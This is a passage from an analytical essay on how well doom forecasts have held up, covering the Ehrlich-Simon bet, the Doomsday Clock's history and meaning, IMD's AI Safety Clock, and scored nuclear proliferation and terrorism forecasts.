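The 98 results are much weaker evidence than they appear, because neighbouring periods share nine of their ten years. Only about ten separate decades fit into the data. An earlier study by McClintick and Emmett, which Kiel and colleagues cite, found that Simon would have won the bet by large margins in five of the twentieth century's ten decades, and would also have won a bet on the whole century. Ehrlich could win most of the ten-year bets while prices fell over the century, because a few steep falls can outweigh many smaller rises. The result depends on when the bet starts and how long it lasts.

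A single bet would be weak evidence even if the starting year had been typical. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that Simon would win 70 per cent of such bets and that Ehrlich would. After seeing Simon win once, that person should raise the probability of the first view from 50 per cent to only 70 per cent.

Prices are also a flawed measure of scarcity. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, argued that they show how scarce resources are relative to one another, not how much of each is left, and concluded that Simon was lucky. Kiel and colleagues noted that prices also respond to recessions, wars, cartels and speculation. The bet was about metals, so it could not test Ehrlich's famine forecasts, which had already failed by 1980.

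Simon turned down a further bet in 1995. Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider had proposed betting on 15 trends that they expected to worsen between 1994 and 2004, including carbon dioxide in the air, global temperature, air pollution in Asia, the number of species and the gap between rich and poor. According to Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and the Bet* (2026), Simon thought the trends had too little to do with human welfare. Ehrlich would certainly have won on carbon dioxide and temperature. But Simon's objection was reasonable, because he had claimed that people would live better despite changes in the environment, and on food and life expectancy they did.

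### Did the Green Revolution rescue the forecast?

The most common defence of Ehrlich is that the Green Revolution prevented the famines. Scientists bred varieties of wheat and rice that produced far more grain with enough water and fertiliser. The plant breeder Norman Borlaug won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970 for his part in this work, which greatly increased India's wheat harvest.

Ehrlich already knew about the Green Revolution when he finished the first edition of *The Population Bomb* in about April 1968. In it he cited an estimate by the American agricultural official Lester Brown that farmers had planted 16 million acres with the new grains in the 1967–68 season, an area Brown thought might double the next year. West Pakistan expected its wheat crop to beat the previous record by about 10 per cent. Ehrlich wrote that the new grains could at least double yields in the right conditions,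 and he thought they had more potential than any other programme to reduce the famines he expected.

Ehrlich nevertheless advised governments to plan on the more pessimistic estimates. He quoted a warning from William Paddock, a plant pathologist, that India had adopted Mexican wheat after little testing and that unknown diseases might attack it. That concern was sensible in 1968, but it was a reason to be uncertain about the harvest, and Ehrlich had told his readers that famine was coming "in spite of any crash programs". If he had written that hundreds of millions would starve *unless the new grains succeeded*, he would have made a projection whose condition was not met, because the grains did succeed.

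Correcting Ehrlich's forecast for the assumption that failed, as Hausfather and colleagues did for Hansen's, would excuse too much, because how much food farmers could grow was the main thing Ehrlich was trying to predict. If hundreds of millions of people would have starved without the new grains, then he understood the danger and was wrong only about farming, but nobody can check this in the way that climate scientists can measure forcing. Borlaug's admirers sometimes say that he saved a billion lives, which Econlib considers an exaggeration, since India had only 548 million people in 1971. Even without the new grains, more trade and food aid would have prevented some of the deaths.

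The 1971 edition was slightly more cautious. Ehrlich wrote that the people most involved in the Green Revolution said it could "at the very best buy us only a decade or two". Hunger kept falling after those two decades ended in 1991.

### Did the warnings prevent the famines?

The Green Revolution began too early for *The Population Bomb* to have helped bring it about, so the book did not defeat its own forecast in that way. When it appeared, Borlaug had been breeding wheat for many years, and farmers in India and Pakistan were already planting the new varieties. No major newspaper reviewed the book for four months. It became a best-seller only after Ehrlich appeared on television in February 1970, and Borlaug won his Nobel Prize later that year.

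Older warnings are more likely than Ehrlich's book to have persuaded governments and foundations to pay for crop research. William Vogt's *Road to Survival*, which influenced Ehrlich as a student, came out in 1948. From 1954 the Hugh Moore Fund, a campaign group, distributed over 2 million copies of the pamphlet that gave Ehrlich's book its title. To show that these warnings had an effect, a historian would need to find people who funded the research because of them. Even then, the credit would belong to the earlier writers rather than to Ehrlich.

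Ehrlich's warnings had more influence on birth control than on farming. He wanted governments to limit population growth "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". According to Air & Space/Smithsonian, his public statements contributed to a wave of alarm in which international organisations funded programmes to lower birth rates in poor countries. Some were brutal. In the 1970s and 1980s many Indian states required men and women to be sterilised before they could get water, electricity, ration cards or medical care. Doctors sterilised more than 8 million people in a single year, when India's wheat harvest had already greatly increased.

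Ehrlich did not consider himself responsible for these abuses, and he did not advocate the programmes' brutality. He reported in 1968 that India had already had an official birth control programme since 1951, and that there had been talk of compulsory sterilisation for fathers of three or more children. He discussed the practical difficulties of such a plan but set aside its ethical and political problems. He was therefore one influence among several, but the episode shows why an overstated warning can do harm even if the danger is real.

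Lower birth rates cannot explain why the predicted famines did not happen, either. Most of the people who needed food in the 1970s had been born before the book came out, and the population kept growing throughout the decade. Birth rates later fell more than Ehrlich expected, which has helped limit the demand for food since.

### Was he early but right?

In *The Population Bomb Revisited*, Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009) defended the original book, arguing that its basic message was "even more important today than it was forty years ago". The historian writing for The Conversation took a similar view, saying that Ehrlich "got much right, even if many details and his timing were off". He argued that population growth worsens climate change and that intensive farming could still backfire.

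A forecaster who was merely early should be able to point to events moving in the predicted direction. Maslowski can do so for Arctic summer ice, but Ehrlich could not for famine. The share of people who were hungry fell by more than half in the 50 years after his book. A future famine might still kill hundreds of millions, but it would not show that his reasons for expecting one in the 1970s were correct.

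The defence works better for some of his environmental warnings. He wrote in 1968 that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels was strengthening the greenhouse effect, while dust and other pollution cooled the planet, and that nobody could yet predict the overall result. He warned that a few degrees of warming or cooling could be very serious. This passage has held up much better than the prologue, largely because he admitted what scientists did not know.

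### How Ehrlich treated his misses

Ehrlich conceded that the book had weaknesses, but not that its central argument was wrong. He said he had not focused enough on overconsumption and inequality. At 85 he told Air & Space/Smithsonian that he would leave the scenarios out if he could write the book again, because people kept quoting them as predictions. He also pointed out, correctly, that famines had struck India, Bangladesh, Cambodia and parts of Africa in the 1970s, but he had predicted famines many times larger. He considered the decline in hunger temporary and still expected the death rate to rise.

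In 2023 Ehrlich said that he had made some mistakes, "but no basic ones". *The Cruelty Is the Point*, an essay from the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours technological solutions to environmental problems, quotes the remark as evidence that nothing could change his mind. Ehrlich set no final date for the collapse he expected, so no single year could refute his belief in it, and he could accept that his timing was wrong without giving up that belief.

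Ehrlich died in March 2026, aged 93, and most of the reassessments that followed were harsh. The Breakthrough Institute's writer counted hundreds of critical posts on social media that week and named the climate scientist Michael Mann as one of Ehrlich's few vocal defenders. The writer also argued that Ehrlich's errors were evident at the time. Ehrlich's own book supports this, because it shows he knew that agricultural experts had already become more hopeful. It quotes Brown's view in 1968 that the overall trend in production would be upward.

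Reason went further and called him "never right but never in doubt". That is unfair to his passage on carbon dioxide and his account of how fast the population was growing. The obituary also lists other people's failed forecasts, such as a 1970 prediction by S. Dillon Ripley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, that 75 to 80 per cent of animal species would be extinct by 1995. In 1979 Norman Myers, who later forecast 50 million environmental refugees, suggested that the world could lose a quarter of all species by 2000. Ehrlich was therefore not the only prominent scientist of the period to expect disaster much too soon, though a list of failures can't show how often environmentalists were wrong.

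A paper he co-wrote, published the week he died, argued that the Earth can sustain only 2.5 billion people. The planners in his optimistic 1968 scenario had aimed for a population of 2 billion.

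## What does the Doomsday Clock measure?

The Doomsday Clock, the nuclear-risk community's most famous warning, is a picture of a clock on which midnight stands for catastrophe. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moves the hands to show how much danger it thinks the world is in. Unlike Paul Ehrlich's famine forecasts, which could be proved wrong because he gave dates and numbers, the Clock predicts neither, so it is a signal of urgency rather than a forecast.

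In 2015 a sceptical journalist asked why anyone should believe the Bulletin this time, since it had been moving the Clock's hands for 68 years and the world had not ended. The panel members replied that they were "not in the business of forecasting", according to *Doomsday Clock moves closer to midnight* (2015), an essay in The Conversation by the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg. If they are right, the Clock's settings can't be counted as false alarms or as successful forecasts.

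### Who sets the Clock

Scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, founded the Bulletin in 1945 as a newsletter. When it became a magazine two years later, Martyl Langsdorf, an artist whose husband had worked on the project, designed a cover showing a clock at seven minutes to midnight. She later said she chose seven because "it suited my eye", according to *A history of the Doomsday Clock in 4 minutes* (English, 2024). Every later setting was therefore an adjustment from a starting point chosen for how it looked.

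The Bulletin's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, first moved the hands in 1949, after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. He consulted his colleagues and set the clock to three minutes to midnight. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, he was responsible for every move until he died in 1973, and the board of directors then took over. The Science and Security Board, a panel of specialists in nuclear risk, climate change and new technologies, now sets the clock in consultation with a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates.

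The Bulletin explains each decision in a written statement, but it has no formula for turning its reasons into minutes or seconds. In an interview with Esquire Singapore, *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock*, its representative called the setting "a judgment by experts". These are some of the main settings:

| Year | Time to midnight | Main reasons the Bulletin gave |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | First appearance |
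| 1949 | 3 minutes | First Soviet atomic test |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet hydrogen bombs |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere |
| 1972 | 12 minutes | Treaties limiting missiles and missile defences |
| 1984 | 3 minutes | Collapse of dialogue between the superpowers |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War and deep cuts in nuclear arsenals |
| 2007 | 5 minutes | North Korean nuclear test, fears about Iran, climate change |
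| 2020 | 100 seconds | Nuclear and climate dangers, made worse by online disinformation |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | War in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Leaders' failure to change course |
| 27 January 2026 | 85 seconds | Rivalry between major powers and the collapse of international cooperation |

The website for the Bulletin's *November 2026* issue still shows the Clock at 85 seconds to midnight. The next announcement should come in January 2027, according to Talker News' *Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?* (2026).

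For its first decades the Clock was mainly about nuclear weapons. In 2007 the board added climate change and new developments in the life sciences and other technologies, though the Bulletin had already cited "crises of resources" when it moved the hands forward in 1980.

The Clock now covers a long list of dangers. In its 2026 statement, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists discussed three conflicts involving nuclear powers, record levels of carbon dioxide, and the possible creation of "mirror life" (synthetic organisms that might spread without natural controls). It warned that AI could help people design new pathogens, and that the United States, Russia and China were adopting AI across their armed forces. It also said that the rise of autocracy made these dangers harder to reverse, though it did not consider autocracy an existential threat in itself.

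### What a minute means

Midnight on the Clock has no fixed definition. In 1953 the Bulletin wrote of atomic explosions striking midnight "for Western civilization". Rogers's CNN report *Doomsday Clock 2026* (2026) defines midnight as the moment when people have made the Earth uninhabitable. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) says the Clock shows how long humanity has left to avert "global catastrophe". A war between India and Pakistan that killed ten million people would not count as midnight under CNN's definition, but it might under UChicago's.

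The minutes don't stand for time, either. In 1949 the Bulletin told readers that it was not advising them "that doomsday is near", or that bombs would start falling within a month or a year. In 1953 it came closer to a forecast, writing that "only a few more swings of the pendulum" would bring atomic explosions from Moscow to Chicago. An analyst can't score that prediction without knowing how long a swing lasts, though few readers at the time would have expected a few swings to take more than 70 years.

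Nor do the minutes stand for probabilities. HuffPost UK's *Apocalypse Soon* complained in 2012 that the numbers give an impression of precision, although it is unclear how much more likely a catastrophe becomes when the hands move by a minute. Two simple ways of converting them give very different answers:

- If every second represents the same amount of danger, then 2026 is only slightly worse than 1953. The 35 seconds between those settings are less than 4 per cent of the distance the hands have moved since 1991.
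- If danger is inversely proportional to the time left, then 2026 is 41 per cent more dangerous than 1953 (120 ÷ 85 = 1.41) and 12 times as dangerous as 1991 (1,020 ÷ 85 = 12).

The Bulletin has not endorsed either reading. Its statements sometimes refer to probability. In 2015 and 2016, the board called the probability of global catastrophe "very high", but it gave no number or date.

Stuart Armstrong, another Oxford researcher, thought this vagueness was a virtue. He argued in the Oxford Martin School's *Climate change has kept the Doomsday Clock ticking* that the probabilities are extremely hard to estimate, partly because they depend on guesses about politics in several countries. That is a good reason to give a wide range or no number, but a group that never gives numbers can't find out from its record whether it worries too much or too little.

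### Does the Clock rank dangerous years correctly?

Both conversions put the years in the same order, so the Clock could still be useful as a ranking, and the Bulletin treats it as one. A Bulletin representative told Esquire Singapore that in 2018, when the hands stood at two minutes to midnight, "we thought things were as dangerous as they were in 1953". In 2020 the board wrote that the world was more dangerous than it had ever been, even at the height of the Cold War.

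The obvious test is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. The Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout, the same setting as in 1947 and about five times as far from midnight as today. The Bulletin's staff were worried, however. Rachel Bronson, who later led the organisation, said in The Brussels Times' *'Real and palpable fear'* that its editor spent part of the crisis on a plane, wondering whether there would be anywhere left to land and writing an introduction that he thought might never be published.

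The Bulletin says, in an explanation republished by Transcend, that it did not move the Clock during the Cuban missile crisis because too little was known at the time about the standoff or how it would end. Afterwards the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals and signed the test ban, and the Bulletin moved the hands back to 12 minutes to midnight. Someone who looked only at the settings would see that the world became safer soon after 1962, but would not know there had been a crisis.

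The Bulletin couldn't update a magazine cover in time to reflect the Cuban missile crisis, which lasted less than two weeks, and some dangers were secret. According to Beard and Bronson's *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (2023), it was largely unknown until 2002 that the Soviet naval officer Vasili Arkhipov had argued against using a nuclear weapon from a submarine during the crisis. UnHerd's *It's time for the doom mongers to clock off* (2020) accepts that the Bulletin could not have reacted to events it did not know about. It raises the same problem with September 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. The Bulletin moved the hands from four minutes to midnight to three a few months later, but it did so because diplomacy had broken down.

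The Clock's settings left out some of the most dangerous moments of the Cold War, though the people who set it can be excused because those moments were secret. The record is better when a close call becomes public. In 1995 Russia's military mistook a scientific rocket for a nuclear missile, and the Bulletin mentioned the incident when it moved the hands forward that year. But the response can be slow even when the danger is public. The Washington Free Beacon's *'Doomsday Clock' Will Remain Unchanged Under Biden* criticised the Bulletin for not moving the hands in 2022 when Russia put its nuclear forces on high alert. The Bulletin moved them to 90 seconds to midnight the following January.

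The settings also fit poorly with the number of weapons. *Five to* (2007), a post on the history blog Airminded, notes that the Soviet Union had very few strategic warheads in the 1950s, when the hands were at two or three minutes to midnight. A serious two-way nuclear war became possible only in the 1960s, when the hands were further from midnight. More than 40,000 weapons remained in 1995, after the first post-Cold War cuts, and the arsenals of the 1980s were larger. By January 2026 the total had fallen to about 12,321, according to Common Dreams' *The Doomsday Clock and Nuclear Reality* (2026), yet the Clock was closer to midnight than at any time in those decades.

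This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the number of warheads affects how bad a war would be more than how likely it is. Two hostile countries with a few hundred weapons each and no contact between their leaders could be more likely to fight than two with 20,000 each and a hotline. The Bulletin's representative made a similar argument to Esquire Singapore. In the 1960s and 1970s, governments were building "an architecture to keep the technologies at bay", so the world could become safer while arsenals grew. That architecture has since decayed. In January 2026 the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons was days from expiring, and Daniel Holz, who chairs the Science and Security Board, told UChicago News that nothing would then prevent "a runaway nuclear arms race".

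Simon Beard, a researcher at Cambridge, suggests in Inverse's *Is the Doomsday Clock legit?* that the Clock is better understood as a measure of how world leaders are responding to global risks than of when catastrophe might strike. The history of its settings supports him. By 2022 the hands had moved back eight times and forward 16 times, according to The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock*, and they have moved forward three times since. Five of the eight moves back followed the signing of an arms treaty, and another, in 2010, came during talks on a new one. In *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026), the Bulletin says that renewed arms talks, contact between nuclear rivals and a commitment not to resume testing would help push the hands back.

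On this reading, the Clock did not fail in 1962, because it wasn't measuring how close the two sides were to war that October. But the latest setting then doesn't mean that the world is in more danger than ever, since leaders can neglect a small danger or work hard on a large one.

The wider scope since 2007 makes comparisons between decades harder still. Suppose the chance of a nuclear catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, and the board then starts to count three other dangers with a chance of 0.5 per cent each. If they are independent, the combined chance is

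1 − (0.99 × 0.995³) ≈ 2.5 per cent.

The Clock should then move forward, even though the world is no more dangerous. If the nuclear danger later halved, the total would still be about 2 per cent, twice the original figure. These invented probabilities show how nuclear war could become less likely while the hands moved towards midnight.

Nine of the ten moves since the start of 2007 have been forward, compared with ten of the 17 before then. The new dangers may have contributed, but so may the decline of arms control, and the three moves just before 2007 were all forward too. The Breakthrough Institute's *Risk and Time in the Anthropocene* questions whether one clock can usefully cover risks as different as a nuclear explosion and a gradually warming climate. A separate reading for each danger would answer much of this objection by showing which had changed.

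Statistical tests of the Clock are scarce. InvestorPlace's *What Is the Doomsday Clock?* describes one by the investment researcher Steve LeCompte, who compared the minutes to midnight with the annual return of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. He found "practically no relationship". This is little evidence about whether the Clock's settings are right, because share prices depend mostly on other things and investors may not price in a catastrophe after which nobody could pay them.

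### Fear as a method

*What is the Doomsday Clock?* (Atkins, 2023) reports that Rabinowitch hoped the Clock would "frighten men into rationality". Critics such as the psychologist Steven Pinker object to this use of fear. If the board chooses a setting for its effect on the public, the setting may not even show how worried the board members are. A board that privately thought the danger had fallen slightly might leave the hands where they were to avoid encouraging complacency.

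The Breakthrough Institute has also argued that apocalyptic warnings distract people from larger, ordinary risks and make it harder to accept a small risk to reduce a big one, which can lead to inaction. Nuclear power is a plausible example of this tradeoff, since it produces little carbon dioxide but carries some risk of accidents and of helping nuclear weapons spread.

The Bulletin replies that it wants to spur action, not to spread fear. Alexandra Bell, its president, told UChicago News that the Clock is "a metaphor for the amount of danger that we're in" and "a call to action". Each Clock statement includes steps governments could take, and the hands can move back as well as forward.

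Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, told Inverse that one reasonable test of the Clock is whether people talk about it when the time changes, and that they do. He said it "never has" produced public outcry or radical change. This is one historian's impression, but if he is right, the Clock has neither frightened people into rationality nor paralysed them. Surveying similar groups of people just before and just after a January announcement would be a better test.

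If attention is the measure of success, the board has a reason to keep moving the hands, but it left them in place in five of its 12 January announcements from 2015 to 2026. The other seven all moved the hands closer to midnight, covering most of the distance that remained. The hands moved by five minutes in 1960 but by only one second in 2025. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2025 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2025), the board argued that the world was already so close to disaster that even a one-second move should be taken as a sign of extreme danger.

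This makes the scale hard to read, because a small move near midnight is supposed to mean as much as a large one further away. It also leaves little room to show that the situation has become worse. If a country used a nuclear weapon in war next year, the board could move the clock forward by at most 85 seconds. At the other end of the scale, the 1991 setting of 17 minutes to midnight was outside the part of the clock face that Langsdorf had drawn.

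Critics of the Clock disagree about which way it errs. The American Spectator's *The Doomsday Clock Is Running on Politics, Not Science* accuses the Bulletin of routinely treating the United States as the main source of instability and moving the hands forward regardless of the actual risk. The Bulletin's 2026 statement gives this some support, since it criticises President Trump's administration by name on several subjects, but it also blames Russia and China for becoming more aggressive. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, argued that moving the Clock forward one second in 2025 was far too little given how much the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East had worsened. Neither criticism can be shown to be right, because a second on the Clock has no agreed meaning.

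Rühle (2017), in *The Trouble with Doomsday*, points out that the Clock's supporters accept that it is a symbol but also stress the board's long deliberations and the Nobel laureates behind it, as though the setting were a finding. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then head of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, defended the Clock on the grounds that it rests on "solid scientific and geopolitical analysis". That analysis can be sound, but the setting is still an informed opinion rather than a measurement, like a doctor saying "I'm very worried" after a careful examination without estimating the patient's chance of survival.

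### What the Clock adds to a forecasting record

The Clock signals urgency, so it does not belong in a tally of correct and incorrect forecasts. Its 19 moves toward midnight, out of 27 in total, are not evidence of bias, because the danger may really have grown.

The Clock provides a dated record, covering almost eight decades, of how much alarm one organisation chose to express. That record can guard against hindsight. In the early 1970s the Bulletin set the hands at 12 minutes to midnight, which anyone who now says that experts always considered those years terrifying would have to explain. An analyst can also compare the settings with the same experts' dated or probabilistic forecasts. If the hands kept moving closer to midnight while those experts' probabilities stayed the same, the Clock would be tracking something other than their estimate of the risk.

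The statements that accompany the Clock's settings sometimes make stronger claims than the settings themselves, and some of those claims are optimistic. When the Bulletin moved the hands away from midnight in 2010, it wrote that "we are poised to bend the arc of history" toward a world without nuclear weapons. In 2026 it described a "full-blown arms race". The 2010 claim was too vague to score as a forecast, but anyone who relied on it would have expected a safer world than the one that followed.

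### A clock for AI

At least one imitation of the Doomsday Clock covers only AI. IMD, a Swiss business school, launched its AI Safety Clock in September 2024 at 29 minutes to midnight, with midnight defined as the point at which AI systems outside human control could do significant harm. IMD moved the clock to 20 minutes over its first year (IMD, 2025) and to 18 minutes, its latest setting, in March 2026 (IMD, 2026).

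IMD's *AI Safety Clock* describes a more elaborate method than the Bulletin's. IMD staff follow more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, and combine what they find with expert opinion on how capable AI systems are, how independently they act and how much they can do in the physical world. They also consider regulation. But an increase in news about AI can reflect more coverage rather than more danger, and IMD does not say how likely midnight is or when it might come.

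IMD contrasts its approach with the "speculative opinions" of people such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicts human-level AI by 2029. IMD says it does not claim to predict uncontrolled AI. In 2030 people will be able to score Kurzweil's forecast, if they can agree on what counts as human-level AI, but they will not be able to score IMD's clock setting of 18 minutes.

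## How have dated nuclear forecasts turned out?

Scientists, strategists and politicians have made nuclear forecasts with dates and numbers, so these can be scored, unlike the Doomsday Clock. Most of the forecasts whose dates have passed were too pessimistic. No one has used a nuclear weapon in an attack since 1945, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many experts expected in the 1960s.

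### War within ten years

Around 1960 the British novelist C. P. Snow told an American audience, in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, that the United States and the Soviet Union could accept some risk and limit nuclear weapons, beginning with an agreement to stop testing them. If they did not, he said, the arms race would speed up, and China and several other countries would have stocks of bombs within six years. He called it a certainty that within ten years at most "some of those bombs are going off", through accident, folly or madness.

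By the early 1970s no bomb had gone off outside a test. The arms race had continued, although the Americans, Soviets and British agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Snow's defenders could say this treaty meant his condition was not met, but it still allowed underground tests. China tested a bomb in 1964, roughly when Snow expected, but the several other new nuclear states he predicted did not appear.

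Snow, who had trained as a scientist, based his forecast on statistics. If enough countries make enough bombs, he argued, some of the bombs will explode. James Scouras, in *Framing the Questions*, makes a similar point: any constant yearly risk, however small, approaches certainty given enough time. This is correct, but it doesn't say how long the wait will be. For war or an accident to be 99 per cent likely within ten years, the risk has to be about 37 per cent a year:

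1 − (1 − 0.37)¹⁰ ≈ 0.99.

At 1 per cent a year, the chance over ten years is less than 10 per cent. Snow gave no reason to prefer certainty to that figure. He needed certainty for his argument, because he told his listeners that no sane person hesitates between a risk and a certainty. If he had said 30 per cent, they would have had to weigh one risk against another.

*Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) reports that most independent experts in the 1980s expected a relentless arms race and growing instability. Some forecasts were calmer. The American scholar Michael Mandelbaum, for example, wrote in 1983 that the superpowers would keep their weapons, continue to deter each other and not use them. He was right that they would not use them, but he also expected their arms race to last into the twenty-first century.

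### Lists of future nuclear powers

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that the world could have 15 to 25 nuclear states in the 1970s. It had about seven by the end of that decade. Five countries had tested bombs by 1964, India exploded a device in 1974, and Israel almost certainly had weapons, though it has never confirmed this. Kennedy described a possibility, not strictly a forecast, but even the low end of his range was about twice the actual number.

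A month earlier, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had sent him a more careful estimate. McNamara thought at least eight more countries might get the bomb within a decade: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel did so in that time, though India followed a year later and South Africa around the end of the 1970s. McNamara also rated how much each country wanted the bomb, and most of the eight ratings were low or unclear. Kennedy left those ratings out, which Yusuf thinks increased alarm among independent experts.

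Yusuf, then a researcher at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, reviewed six decades of such forecasts. He read declassified American documents and work in English by experts from several countries. He concluded that the forecasts were "far more pessimistic than actual developments", and that independent experts were more pessimistic than intelligence agencies. He did not score every forecast by a fixed rule, so his review can't supply an average error, and striking forecasts may have had a better chance of getting into it. These are some of the forecasts he describes:

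| Forecast | Made | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The first Soviet bomb will probably come in mid-1953 | 1949 | The Soviet Union tested one five days after the report |
| The Soviet Union will have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961 | 1957 | It had four |
| China could test a bomb between 1962 and 1964 | 1960 | It did so in 1964 |
| Only India is in a position to get the bomb in the next several years | 1966 | India exploded a device in 1974 |
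| Ten more countries have the potential and incentive to build nuclear explosives | 1975 | Two of them did, Pakistan and South Africa |

American intelligence agencies made all five forecasts. The first was a serious underestimate, and the agencies also underestimated the Soviet Union's medium-range missiles throughout the Cold War. Yusuf counts the 1966 forecast as correct, although most historians think Israel had built its first weapons by the following year.

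Every country that eventually built nuclear weapons had been on someone's list of countries that might. This is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because a forecaster who lists enough countries will rarely miss one.

Yusuf thinks the early lists were too long because forecasters looked at which countries could build a bomb rather than which ones wanted to. In 1960 the National Planning Association, an American research group, used measures of industry and technology to identify 12 countries that could each make two to four plutonium weapons within five years. It may have been right about their ability, but only France, China and India went on to build bombs. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in the same year that no country able to make atomic weapons had yet resisted the temptation, but he was generalising from very few cases.

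In 1962 two British writers, Leonard Beaton and John Maddox, pointed out that India, Sweden, Israel and Canada could build the bomb and had chosen not to. They expected this restraint to last. In 1966, after China's test, Beaton wrote that eight more countries could join the nuclear powers between 1975 and 1985, and that there could be 32 by 1995. He had been too optimistic about India and Israel, and that one test then seems to have made him much too pessimistic.

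Many experts may have made the same mistake because they thought about the subject in the same way. Pelopidas (2011) argues in *Oracles of Proliferation* that American experts and policymakers share a "proliferation paradigm", a view of nuclear history that shapes what they notice and expect. If so, agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems.

### A terrorist bomb

After the attacks of September 2001, attention turned to nuclear terrorism. In his 2004 book *Nuclear Terrorism*, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison wrote that, without significant new preventive measures, terrorists would "more likely than not" explode a nuclear bomb somewhere in the world within a decade. He bet colleagues $51 against their $49 that it would happen before the end of 2014. He describes losing these bets in the 2018 *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* issue of *PRISM*, a US Defense Department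 journal.

Allison was also one of 85 experts who answered a questionnaire from Richard Lugar, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. On average, they put the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years at 29.2 per cent (Lugar 2005, *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*). Most thought terrorists were more likely than a government to carry it out.

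The answers behind this average varied widely, from 0 to 100 per cent, and Scouras puts their standard deviation at about 26 percentage points. The median was 20 per cent. Four of the 79 people who answered the question said that an attack was certain, and without them the average would have been about 25 per cent. Scouras also noticed an odd cluster of answers between 50 and 59 per cent. Some of these people may have said "fifty-fifty" because they had no idea, but the survey didn't ask for their reasoning.

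The estimates became more frightening as people repeated them. Lugar had estimated that the chance of *any* attack with nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapons could be as high as 70 per cent over ten years. The Bellona Foundation, an environmental group, reported this in a headline as a 70 per cent chance of "a Nuclear Terrorist Act". *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) collects this citation and many others.

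Carl Bialik of the *Wall Street Journal* suspected that the survey was too alarming. He argued in 2005 that arms experts have "a natural bias toward overstating risk", because a greater danger makes their expertise more valuable and can bring them prominence and funding. The respondents were certainly advocates for a cause. None of them thought their country was spending too much on stopping the spread of weapons, and more than a quarter said the top priority should be a programme Lugar had helped to create, or one of its aims. Lugar had invited people whose opinions he valued, and he said the survey was not a scientific poll. But this shows only that the experts had a motive to exaggerate.

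### What one quiet decade can show

The ten years passed without a nuclear attack, so the survey's average forecast of 29 per cent has a Brier score of 0.29², or about 0.08. A forecast of 3 per cent would have scored 0.0009, which is much better.

But the outcome is only weak evidence that the 3 per cent forecaster understood the danger better. If she was right, there was a 97 per cent chance of a quiet decade, and if the experts were right, there was still a 71 per cent chance. The evidence favours her by

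0.97 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 1.4 to 1.

After one quiet decade, someone who began by trusting both forecasts equally should be 58 per cent confident in the lower one. It would take about ten such decades before they should favour it by 20 to 1. But that one decade was enough to refute the four experts who had said 100 per cent, because their forecasts left no chance of a quiet decade.

A December 2009 post on the blog Arms Control Wonk said that 2010 would have to be "a very gruesome year" for Lugar's five-year estimates to be valid. But the experts' average estimates for the four kinds of attack over five years ranged from 16 to 27 per cent. Even if the four risks were independent, that would leave a 39 per cent chance of no attack at all, so five years without an attack would not show that the estimates were wrong.

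Allison used the same reasoning to defend himself. If a coin has a 51 per cent chance of landing heads, he wrote, one toss that lands tails is very little evidence about whether it is weighted. It would take a lifetime without an attack to show that his estimate was wrong. He was right that one miss is weak evidence. But in the same article he forecast that the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack before the end of 2024 was 51 per cent or higher, and again no attack came. If 51 per cent was correct both times, the chance of two misses was 0.49², or 24 per cent. If 3 per cent was correct both times, it was 94 per cent. The evidence now favours the lower figure by about 4 to 1, which is substantial but not conclusive.

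Lugar also asked in his survey how many countries would join the nuclear powers. This question is less famous but provides a better test of bias. Only North Korea has joined since, first testing a bomb in 2006.

| Forecast period | Average answer | Median answer | New nuclear states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.8 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 years | 4.0 | 4 | 1 |
| 20 years | 7.5 | 6 | 1 |

The five-year forecasts were close. The 20-year forecasts ran to 2025, and all but three of the 63 respondents had expected at least two new nuclear states by then. This is stronger evidence of overstatement than the absence of an attack, because it shows how far off the forecasts were. But the answers may rest on shared assumptions, so they are closer to one test than to 63. One respondent, for example, expected Iran's programme to speed up similar efforts in Egypt, Syria, Saudi Arabia and Algeria. That did not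 happen, and if many others expected it too, their forecasts failed for the same reason.

### Near misses and missing witnesses

The whole period since 1945 seems to provide much stronger evidence than a single decade. If every decade had carried a 29 per cent risk of a nuclear attack, the chance of eight decades in a row without one would have been about 6 per cent. At 3 per cent a decade, it would have been 78 per cent. That favours the lower figure by about 12 to 1, although the comparison assumes a constant risk and offers little evidence about new dangers.

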